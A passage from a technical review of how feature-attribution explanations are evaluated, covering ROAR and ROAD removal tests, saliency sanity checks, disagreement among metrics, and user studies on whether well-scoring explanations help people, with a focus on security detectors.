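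ROAR has the same weakness as Arreche and Abdallah's test, because the retrained network may rely on other features, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. A toy detector retrained without the formatting token may learn to recognise the copying call and perform just as well. A fully correct explanation of the original detector would then get a poor score. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) leaves ROAR out of its comparison for this reason.

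Hooker and colleagues reply that investigators can detect redundant features by removing more and more of the input and watching for a sudden fall in accuracy. This works if the explanation ranks all the redundant features highly, but the explanation that marks only the copying call does not. They also tried keeping the top pixels and retraining, but the methods scored so similarly that the test barely distinguished them.

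### What the gaps give away

A retrained network can also learn from the shape of the removed region. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A reasonable explanation marks the object, so removal leaves a hole on the left in one class and on the right in the other. The retrained network can tell the classes apart by the position of the hole, so accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a poor score.

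They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, to check whether this happens in practice. They trained a network only on the masks, the black-and-white maps of which pixels an explanation had selected. It classified almost 80% of the test examples correctly, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

Their analysis splits the information that remains after removal into three terms. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the picture after someone has filled the holes. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

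$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. On the right, $I(C; x' \mid M)$ is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. $I(C; M)$ is the information in the shape of the mask. The last term is the information the mask would add to the filled picture. If the holes are all one flat colour, anyone can recover the mask from the picture, so the last term is zero and does not cancel the leak from the mask's shape.

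The repair is to fill in the removed pixels less conspicuously. Rong and colleagues estimate each missing pixel from its eight neighbours, weighting each direct neighbour by 1/6 and each diagonal one by 1/12, and add a little noise. They ranked eight explanation methods twice, once by removing the most relevant pixels first and once by removing the least relevant first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with flat filling and 0.61 with the new filling. Retraining made little difference once the filling was better, so they dropped it. The resulting test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), took 33 seconds for one method, compared with more than an hour for ROAR.

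A correlation of 0.61 still leaves a fair amount of disagreement. Rong and colleagues suggest that some of it may be legitimate, since a method might be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels. For security, the larger problem is that the filling relies on neighbouring pixels being alike, and neighbouring code tokens, such as `strcpy` and the bracket that follows it, can't be sensibly averaged.

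### Better scores without more information

Another way to test a metric is to check whether an explanation's score can improve without the explanation gaining any information about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; presented at a workshop in 2026) shows that it can. The argument starts from a theorem in information theory that processing an explanation without consulting the model cannot add information about the model. Blurring is processing of this kind, so if it improves the score, the improvement can't be due to a better account of the model.

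ROAR scores can improve even when explanations lose all information about the models they are meant to explain. The proof uses two coin flips, where the label is the result of the first. Suppose some models rely on the first flip and others on the second, and each explanation truthfully marks the flip its model relied on. When an explanation marks the second flip, removing that flip leaves the label predictable from the first, so ROAR gives a poor score. If every explanation instead marks the first flip, whatever the model relied on, removing the marked flip always removes the information needed to predict the label, and the ROAR score improves.

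To see whether ordinary image data behaves the same way, they applied two filters to explanation maps. One blurs the map, and the other spreads each local maximum over its surroundings. For each filter, they compared filtered and unfiltered maps 81 times, once for each combination of three datasets, nine kinds of map (including baselines such as random pixels) and three levels of removal.

| Test | Filter that spreads maxima: better score | Blur: better score |
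|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

These figures count how often the average score improved, not by how much, and many of the differences were small. The results for GradCAM were inconclusive. But a simpler comparison on photographs of birds seems to explain the pattern. A retrained network still got 71% right when half of each image was removed as scattered random pixels, but 28% when the same amount was removed as a single random block. Neither choice of pixels used any information about a model, so ROAR partly measures whether the removed pixels are next to one another.

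A developer can benefit from this without being dishonest. Trying several versions of a method and publishing the one with the best score would tend to select the smoother maps. Møller and colleagues go further by training a network directly on the insertion curve. Whether that is a problem depends on the test. For the toy detector that accepts either the copying call or the length, a program could try all 190 pairs of tokens, choose the pair whose removal lowers the score most, and find the correct answer. For the detector that reacts to any blank, the same search could return any pair.

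Some metrics have even simpler loopholes. *DANCE* (2020) uses a fidelity score that multiplies the input by the relevance map and measures how strongly the model still predicts the original class. A map that gives every feature a relevance of 1 leaves the input unchanged and gets the best score. To prevent this, the paper has every method keep the same number of features, but someone still has to choose that number.

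### Explanations that ignore the model

A good score on one model can also be a coincidence. A program could mark stray formatting tokens in any code without using a detector. Its explanations of the toy detector that relies on formatting would still be as good as any method could produce.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed two tests to detect explanation methods that ignore what a network has learned. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compares the explanations before and after. If the method depends on what the network learned, the explanations should differ. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network has not learned how the pictures relate to their true labels, so its explanations should differ from those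 of a network trained on the true labels.

Gradients and GradCAM passed the randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed, however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Their maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard filter that outlines the objects in a picture without using a network. Such maps look convincing because people expect an explanation to follow the outline of the object.

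IG fell somewhere in between, and the verdict on it depends on how one measures similarity. In its explanations of a picture of a bird, the bird remained visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of the network. The correlation between the old and new rankings fell to about zero almost at once when the researchers distinguished positive from negative relevance, but stayed much higher when they ignored the difference.

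*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that test results also depend on the task. When pictures contain more than one object and the training task determines which is relevant, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation pass. The paper accepts that nobody should debug a model with explanations that are independent of it, but concludes that these tests give no reason to prefer one of the two methods. Gevaert and colleagues also found that randomisation test results varied considerably across their eight datasets.

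Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence that a method is faithful. A program that used a network's weights to generate random relevance values would pass. The test can therefore rule out a method but can't show that it is faithful. Researchers sometimes overlook this limit. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to its own image classifier, finds that the maps change after randomisation, and says this suggests that the marked regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result shows only that the maps depend on the weights in some way.

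### Metrics that disagree with each other

If several metrics all measure faithfulness, they should at least roughly agree. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, with methods that psychologists use to test questionnaires. They reasoned that an unreliable metric can't measure faithfulness well, though a reliable one may still measure something else.

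They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and applied four explanation methods, plus an edge detector as a control, to all 10,000 test images. For each image, a metric ranked the methods. They calculated how consistent the rankings were from image to image, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means chance. The highest value they found was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. Without the edge detector, the highest was 0.37. An average over thousands of images may therefore identify a best method but be little help in deciding which explanation to trust for the next image.

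Tomsett and colleagues found that the ranking of explanation methods depended on how they removed pixels. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, the gradient multiplied by the input scored best if they filled the gaps with the average colour, and SHAP scored best if they used random colours. When they removed the least relevant pixels first, the ranking reversed and the edge detector scored best, although it never uses the network. They explain that an edge detector gives low relevance to large areas of even colour, and painting over those areas removes little that the network uses.

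They tested only one network and one task, and present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong. Gevaert and colleagues extended the work to eight datasets and more metrics. They confirmed that the metrics seem to measure different properties, and found that results on one dataset don't necessarily hold on another. They removed at most 15% of the pixels to limit the effect of unnatural images, which is sensible but leaves most of the pixel ranking untested.

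Both groups recommend using several metrics. This is good advice, but agreement among the metrics is less convincing because nearly all of them rely on removing features.

Researchers can check a metric more directly on a model whose workings they know. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) checks four metrics this way, using a transparent model. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) plants a trigger in an image classifier, as Lin and colleagues did, and restores the original pixels where the explanation points. Those pixels come from a clean picture and reveal almost nothing about the false label, so this also avoids the leak through the mask. But a known model may be too simple or too unusual to represent realistic models. Tomsett and colleagues tried this approach in early experiments, but they could obtain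 correct answers only for very simple models, and the results didn't resemble what they later found with realistic ones.

### The model's fault or the explanation's

Defenders of intrinsic metrics can also use the boat example to support their view. A designer who sees that the explanation marks the water learns that the classifier is broken, and would be much worse off with an explanation that marked the hull. Warnecke and colleagues want explanations to be an integral part of any security system based on deep learning, so that designers can find artefacts and remove them from the training data.

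On this view, a test that compares explanations with the real flaw can penalize the explanation method for the model's fault. The explanation that marks the formatting token would score zero because it covers none of the flawed code. The one that marks the copying call would get full marks, although it is wrong about how the detector made its decision.

 This reply succeeds for model designers, though not for a programmer who has to repair the flaw.

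The two kinds of fault are easy to confuse in published comparisons. In the Libxml2 example, GNNExplainer marked a line close to the crash, but removing that line didn't change ReVeal's prediction. ReVeal may never have used the line, in which case GNNExplainer got credit only because the line was near the crash. It's also possible that ReVeal did use the line, but other code was enough for it to flag the function anyway, as with the toy detector that accepts either token.

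*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) is a recent example of the same confusion. It tests a new variant of IG with ROAD on three image classifiers, and also measures how well the maps coincide with the object in the picture. It treats the agreement between these results as evidence that the method is more faithful. But good location is evidence of faithfulness only if the classifier relies on the object. A faithful map of the boat classifier would mark the water and do badly on the location test. The ROAD scores hardly varied between repeated runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.003, but they could still reflect the bias towards blurred maps that Song and colleagues found.

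Experts run into the same difficulty, since they can know their field well enough to notice that something is wrong but still be unable to say where. In *Evaluation of explanation methods in security applications*, Bhusal, Alam and colleagues showed a specialist in network logs several explanations of why a model had flagged a sequence of events. The specialist was surprised that a routine message about receiving a block of data was rated so important, and asked whether the problem lay with the model or the explanation method. A malware expert asked the same about the conflicting lists for PDF files.

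A researcher can often test whether an explanation is true by changing the input in a realistic way. For example, deleting a stray formatting token doesn't change how a program works. If the toy detector's score then falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the detector is at fault and the explanation was right. Nadeem and colleagues ran a similar test by moving the start of a network connection by four weeks.

If the score doesn't change, the explanation may be wrong, or another token may be sufficient by itself. To rule out the second possibility completely, a researcher would have to check whether the marked token makes a difference alongside each of the 524,288 possible groups of the other 19 tokens. Such a full check is feasible for a toy example but not for the 135 features of a PDF detector, so in practice researchers have to test a sample of groups and accept some uncertainty.

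### What the two metrics can rule out

Sparsity can rule out an explanation that is too long for an analyst to read, but it is no evidence of faithfulness or veracity.

Descriptive accuracy can rule out some explanations. If the model's score barely changes when the marked features are removed, those features were not necessary for the output while the rest of the input was present. This rules out an explanation that presents them as the sole reason, but not one that presents them as one sufficient reason among several. The case against an explanation is stronger if keeping only the marked features also fails to preserve the score. If a method does no better than random marks on a given model, its results on that model give no reason to prefer it to random marks.

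A large change in the model's output after the marked features are removed supports the explanation's faithfulness if the altered input is realistic and random removals of the same size and shape have much less effect. Without those controls, the change may come from the damage to the input. Even with them, the result shows only that the model depended on the marked features for this input, and the explanation may omit other features the model used.

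A good score on either metric cannot show that an explanation is true. Neither calculation uses any fact about what the code does, so the explanation that marks the formatting token would get 0.1 and 0.95 whether the function contained a buffer overflow, a missing permission check or no flaw at all.

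## Whether explanations that score well help people more

Even if a good score can't show that an explanation is true, designers could still use scores to choose an explanation method, as long as methods with better scores generally help people more.

For images, the usual scores have mostly been poor guides to which explanation method helps people most, and newer studies have not overturned that finding. The results for text are somewhat better. An experiment in 2026 found that badly misplaced explanations left people close to guessing, so correctness does still matter to them.

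### Comparing two rankings

To test a metric as a forecast, researchers score some explanations with it, give the same explanations to people who have a task to do, and compare the results. Suppose they try five methods and record how often people correctly predict the model's output:

| Method | Metric score | Rank by metric | People's accuracy | Rank by people | Difference $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
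| A | 0.8 | 1 | 72% | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 0.7 | 2 | 74% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 3 | 65% | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 0.5 | 4 | 61% | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 0.4 | 5 | 68% | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For $n$ methods without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{5 \times 24} = 0.6$$

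Five methods can be ranked in 120 orders, and 21 of those would have a rank correlation of 0.6 or more with the metric's ranking. A metric unrelated to how much the explanations help people would therefore do this well about one time in six.

Researchers can get many more data points by comparing individual explanations instead of methods. This tests whether an analyst can use the metric to decide which explanation to rely on, rather than which method to install.

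### Two tests on images

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to decide whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Every participant saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence, and most also saw one kind of explanation.

About half of the participants worked with ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of animals and everyday objects, and the others worked with photographs of 120 dog breeds. A third of the pictures had correct labels and a third had wrong ones. The rest were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them slightly to make the classifier fail.

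| Shown with the label | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and a heatmap of the most eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for a small image region that keeps the classifier's score for the label high. A separate program made the heatmap of the most eye-catching object without using the classifier, yet on ImageNet this heatmap did about as well as the real explanations.

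To test the metrics, they took the 150 unaltered, correctly labelled pictures from each collection and compared people's accuracy on each picture with three scores for its heatmap. All three scores measure whether the heatmap falls on the object, using boxes that people had drawn around it. For GradCAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.22, 0.15 and 0.21. All the others were between −0.12 and 0.07. Even the highest correlation, 0.22, means the score accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's accuracy.

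This is good evidence against those three scores, but they depend on the boxes, so they aren't intrinsic metrics. As with the boat classifier, a faithful heatmap can miss the object, so we can infer little about descriptive accuracy from the result.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, came closer to testing it. They recruited 1,150 people online and used results from 723 who passed their checks. Participants studied five pictures with the model's predictions and, in most groups, explanations. They then predicted the model's output for seven new pictures without explanations, and repeated this twice with fresh examples. If the test had included explanations, one that gave away the label would have looked very useful.

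Their score divides the accuracy of people who trained with explanations by that of people who trained without them:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x))}{P(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x))}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output, $\psi^{(K)}$ is a person who has studied $K$ examples with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}$ is a person who has studied the same examples without them. A value of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. The table combines the three sessions, with statistically significant improvements in bold:

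| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| IG | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Gradients | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control that ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky classifier had learned to rely on background features such as snow. The leaf classifier told apart two plant families that lay people can't easily distinguish, and the fox classifier often confused two species.

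Colin and colleagues compared these results with scores on Deletion, a metric similar to descriptive accuracy that removes the most important pixels first. They describe the relation as weak and possibly inverse. On the first two tasks, the least useful methods were among those with the best Deletion scores. Two other faithfulness metrics were no better at predicting usefulness.

With only six methods, though, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the evidence that faithfulness comes at the expense of usefulness is weak.

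Usefulness also varied by task. The six methods' rankings on the husky and leaf tasks had a correlation of about −0.1, so even testing with people on one task did not predict which methods would help most on the other. Colin and colleagues suggest that GradCAM's coarse maps suit a model that relies on a snowy background, while gradients suit one that relies on the fine veins of a leaf. Any metric that ranked the methods the same way on both tasks would have been wrong on at least one.

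None of the methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for. If both species' ears matter, highlighting the ears doesn't show which ear shape belongs to which species. They found that methods helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Their explanation is plausible, but IG on the leaves is an exception. Its regions looked slightly more alike than those of any method on the foxes, and it still helped.

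Both studies used older image networks and mostly lay participants. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning researchers but did not compare their results with the metrics. The researchers did better with similar training pictures than with GradCAM (77% against 68%).

### Whether the finding has held

A weak correlation between Deletion and usefulness could mean that faithful explanations do not help people much, or that Deletion measures faithfulness poorly.

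More recently, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, had 166 graduates in information technology estimate how accurate an image classifier was from one of three kinds of heatmap. GradCAM helped them most, but the best metric scores went to Guided Backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network. Some metrics were associated with people's performance, though often in a counterintuitive direction. With only three methods, the difference between the most helpful and the best-scoring could easily be chance, but it adds to the earlier evidence of problems with the metrics.

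Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, set the correctness of each explanation themselves, which avoided the uncertainty about metrics. Their 200 participants saw a curve with a heatmap over it and predicted whether a simulated AI would put the curve in class A or class B. The class depended on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to know where to look.

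They shifted the heatmap sideways by different amounts and changed nothing else about it. Each participant had 20 practice trials with feedback, then 20 test trials without it.

| Share of the heatmap in the right place | Average accuracy | Participants who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

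Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The correctness of the explanations clearly mattered, but reducing correctness from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, probably because people were already close to guessing. Many people couldn't use even perfect explanations well, and only 23 of the 51 participants who saw them got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right.

The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, which is unfortunate because designers often have to choose between methods with fairly close scores. Baer and colleagues had 51 people in each group. Given how much participants varied, a study would need about 125 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the observed 6.6 percentage points.

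This experiment is the best evidence that correctness affects understanding, but it doesn't validate the usual metrics. The researchers measured correctness by overlap with a known region and used no trained model, so they could not check whether descriptive accuracy would have detected the errors. The simulated AI also followed the true rule every time, so the experiment can't separate faithfulness from veracity.

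A more limited version of the 2021 finding has therefore held up. The method with the best score may not help people most, but a method that points to the wrong place will probably help them less.

### Text, and language models as judges

The evidence for text is more favourable. Dong Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, had crowd workers read film reviews and newsgroup posts with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guess the classifier's output. The workers' results correlated "moderately" with scores based on deleting the highlighted words.

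That correlation may depend partly on the random highlighting that the study included as a control. On the film reviews, deleting the top words lowered the neural network's confidence by an average of 0.24 for the three best methods, 0.21 for the weakest version of LIME, and only 0.01 for random words. The score easily separates real explanations from random ones, but the best methods are almost tied.

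Given this result, *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), published three years later, overstates the case in saying that no automated metric had been shown to correlate with any human measure of explanation quality. Comparisons with people's opinions have been discouraging too. Yu, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2024) found limited correlations for heatmaps in *Mean Opinion Score as a New Metric for User-Evaluation of XAI Methods*, and *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that combining several metrics gave no robust improvement.

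A newer kind of metric uses a language model in place of the reader. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, showed GPT-5-mini a passage, a question and another model's answer, and asked it to predict that model's answer to a different question about the same passage. It did this with and without an explanation of the first answer. They used 1,204 pairs of questions and three models. The gain is the rise in the percentage of predictions that exactly matched, averaged over the three:

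| Explanation given to the judge | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reasoning that the model wrote before answering | 21.5 |
| Most important sentence | 13.8 |
| Most important sentence and word | 8.6 |
| Justification that the model wrote after answering | 3.5 |
| Top-ranked evidence, rewritten by a language model | 2.1 |
| Most important word | −0.3 |

The fluent rewriting helped very little, which eases the concern that a language model would reward good prose. But much of the gain from the reasoning depends little on which model's answers are being predicted. Reasoning from Llama, one of the three models, improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2. The reasoning may mostly help the judge work out what the passage says.

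Hong and Roth also trained a small model on the explanations to see whether it learned to imitate the original model. The results of the two tests correlated well for step-by-step reasoning but weakly or even negatively for feature attributions, so at least one test must poorly predict how attributions help people. Hong and Roth leave open how closely the judge's results match human understanding.

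According to *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020), Hase and colleagues found a moderate to high correlation between automated and human scores on a similar prediction task, both with experts and with crowd workers. This is the most encouraging result for any automatic score covered here, perhaps because the program attempts the same task as the people. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reports that language models used to rate text agree with people better than older metrics do, but that the correlations are still low to moderate and vary a lot between methods. That finding concerns generated text in general, not explanations of a model's decisions.

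### Are shorter explanations better?

Sparsity is easier to test on people, because researchers can lengthen or shorten an explanation directly.

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) found that longer explanations slowed people down and made them less satisfied, but had little effect on their accuracy. A follow-up with six experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), found that the effect depended on the kind of complexity. Introducing new concepts slowed people in both settings tested, a recipe task and a clinical one. Adding lines had a significant effect only in the recipe task, and repeating variables had no significant effect in either.

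Very short explanations can also leave out too much. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022), people saw part of a film review and tried to predict the model's label. They were right 61% of the time when shown the 10% of the text that a model had selected, and 63% of the time when shown a random 10%. The benefit of showing more text began to level off only at about 40%, but most earlier studies of the same reviews had extracted 10–30%.

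Hong and Roth found something similar with their automated judge. Its gain rose from 13.8 to 16.9 points when they gave it three important sentences instead of one. Single words were nearly useless because they lacked context. This could matter for code, where a marked bracket or variable name may mean little without the rest of the line.

In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), an observational study of students using an AI tutor, each additional 100 words in an answer was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next message. This seems to favour shorter answers, but the tutor may have written more when the student was more confused, and its answers explained schoolwork rather than a model's decision.

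The sparsity metric doesn't penalize explanations for being too short. It is still a reasonable guide when the difference is as large as the one between LRP and LEMNA on the GoldDream sample, but for smaller differences a designer would have to find out how much context the task requires.

### Noisy data or the wrong task

A defender of the metrics can reply that the human results are too noisy to show a real relationship. If people's accuracy on each explanation is itself unreliable, then even a perfect forecast will correlate poorly with it. The standard correction is

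$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{metric}} \times R_{\text{people}}}$$

where each $R$ is a reliability between 0 and 1.

This objection partly applies to the study by Nguyen and colleagues. Their 161 ImageNet participants gave 4,830 judgements on 2,250 combinations of picture and display, or about two for each. If we assume the averages had a reliability of 0.25, the observed correlation of 0.22 for GradCAM would correspond to a true correlation of 0.44. The same correction would raise a correlation of 0.07 to only 0.14, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the other results.

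A score's correlation with human ratings is easier to interpret when we also know how well people agree with one another. *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between an automatic score for the convincingness of citations and one person's ratings. The correlation between that person's ratings and a second person's was only slightly higher, at 0.58. These are opinions from a very small group, though, and agreement about them doesn't show that the citations helped anyone.

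The objection that researchers chose the wrong task seems stronger to me than the one about noise, but I would restate it: faithfulness can make an explanation more helpful only when people need to know what the model relied on. Most people can recognise a cauldron without help. On ImageNet, a heatmap that ignored the classifier worked about as well as GradCAM, so faithfulness could hardly have helped people with that task.

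Security analysts may need a good explanation more, because they can't judge a file at a glance. But none of the studies described here compared metric scores with how well security experts performed, and none used explanations of program code. *Bridging the Explanation Gap in AI Security* (Lukas and Garcia, 2024) bases its evaluation on the tasks of network security practitioners, but a program carries them all out. For the task of understanding a decision, for example, the program changes the features that an explanation ranks highest and counts the steps until the detector's label flips. LIME needed about 1.5 steps with one detector, compared with 8.7 for random rankings, but SHAP needed 35 with another, where random rankings needed only 27. These counts are also intrinsic scores, and nobody knows whether analysts would do better with the methods that score best.

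A study could answer this by correlating scores with analysts' performance across many methods, but it would need about 29 methods to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Deliberately varying the quality of the explanations, as Baer and colleagues did, would be more practical. If analysts' accuracy varied by about 20 percentage points from person to person, detecting a 10-point difference between two levels of quality would take about 50 analysts per level. Four levels would require 200 people, compared with the median of 8 in the user studies that Nadeem and colleagues found. Having each analyst work at every level, with different alerts and in random order, would reduce that number.

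The analysts should judge real alerts, including some that the detector got wrong, and the researchers should record their verdicts and how long they took. Some analysts should get no explanation and others random marks, so that the study can test whether a bad explanation is worse than none. At least one detector should rely on a known artefact. An explanation that reveals the artefact would then score well for faithfulness while directing analysts away from the attack, and the study could measure whether they use it to reject a false alarm or are misled by it.

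## Whether people can tell a good explanation from a bad one

Researchers could skip much of that work if analysts could tell them which explanations were good. The main objection to user studies is that people are bad at judging explanations. They may approve of an explanation that is wrong about the model, which is Jacovi and Goldberg's worry, or prefer one that leads them to worse decisions.

The objection is much stronger against studies that collect opinions than against studies that measure performance. People who like a misleading explanation will rate it highly, but they will also make more mistakes with it, which a researcher who counts mistakes will notice. Four studies from 2020 show how much people's opinions of explanations can differ from their performance with them. None of the studies used security data, and the models they explained are old, but people's reading habits have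 probably changed less than the models have.

### Ratings and correct predictions

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one computer science or statistics course. The students predicted the outputs of two neural networks. One labelled film review excerpts as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

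In the first test, the students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They studied the same examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated the predictions. In the second test, they saw an input and the network's output, then predicted the output for an altered version of the input, first without an explanation and then with one.

The network was wrong on half of the test inputs, so students could not do well just by giving the true answer. In the first test, the explained examples were also separate from the test inputs. Hase and Bansal point out that three earlier studies, including Dong Nguyen's 2018 experiment with highlighted words, had explained the test inputs themselves, so an explanation could give away the network's answer. This flaw weakens the comparatively encouraging evidence for text. Their own first test has a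 smaller flaw, because seeing the examples a second time may have helped the students even without explanations.

The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them the reasons for the output. Besides LIME, they saw explanations from four other methods. Anchor gives a rule that nearly always leads to the same output, the decision-boundary method shows small edits that would reverse the output, the prototype method shows a similar known case, and the composite combines the other four. The table gives the average ratings and the change in accuracy in percentage points.

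| Method | Income: rating | Income: change | Reviews: rating | Reviews: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5.36 | +11.3 | 4.78 | +1.0 |
| Composite | 5.10 | +0.3 | 4.47 | +3.8 |
| Anchor | 4.99 | +5.0 | 3.86 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | 4.61 | +5.3 | 3.85 | −1.9 |
| Prototype | 4.20 | +1.7 | 4.45 | +3.7 |

Only LIME's gain on the income data was statistically significant. LIME also had the highest rating there, but the composite came second in the ratings and last in usefulness. The rank correlation between ratings and gains was 0.3 for income and 0.4 for reviews. With only five methods, correlations of this size could easily be due to chance.

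Ratings of individual explanations didn't clearly predict success either. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. The range for the income data was almost the same. Hase and Bansal caution that these results don't rule out a relation. If the true figure were 5 points per step, predictions would be about 15 points more accurate for explanations rated 6 than for those rated 3, a useful difference. The study gives no reason to rely on ratings, but it is too small to show that they are worthless.

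### Preferences that depend on the task

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether having people predict a model's output is a good substitute for the decisions they actually have to make.

One study used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. The explanation for each judgement was either pictures of four similar meals or a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

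In the first experiment, 183 people who knew the true fat content predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 65 people judged the meals using the AI's recommendations and explanations. Another 19 got only the recommendations, and 18 worked without the AI.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people judging the meals | 37% | 63% |
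| Accuracy in predicting the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Accuracy in judging the meals, AI right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy in judging the meals, AI wrong | 63% | 48% |

When people had to judge the meals, they preferred the ingredient lists, although they followed more wrong recommendations with them. A designer who relied on those preferences would have chosen the riskier explanation. Preferences from the first experiment would have led to the safer one, but only by luck, because accuracy in that experiment was the same with both explanations.

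Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but when they judge a meal they can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. A smaller study fits this account. In it, 11 people, mostly graduate students, judged meals while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as in the first experiment. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention. Researchers who ask analysts to describe their reasoning may therefore change the behaviour they want to observe.

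The explanations improved decisions overall. Accuracy was 46% without the AI, 68% with its recommendations and 74% when it also gave explanations. But anyone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time.

### Specialists misread explanations too

Experience with machine learning helps people judge explanations, but less than one might hope. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset, a trained model and one of two tools for explaining it. One tool displayed SHAP values, and the other displayed a generalized additive model, which adds up separate contributions from each feature that people can plot.

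Kaur and colleagues had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the jump. One participant was not sure of the reason for the jump but accepted it because the explanation "clearly shows it". On average, participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any expression of confusion or suspicion. Participants' average confidence that they understood the charts was 5.6 out of 7.

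A survey of 197 data scientists tested whether they would notice plainly wrong explanations. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names in the charts so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This group rated the explanations about as reasonable as the other group rated the real ones, but had less confidence in the model.

So the wrong explanations had some effect, but participants blamed the model, which was the same for both groups. Someone who takes a bad explanation as evidence of a bad model may discard a detector that works well.

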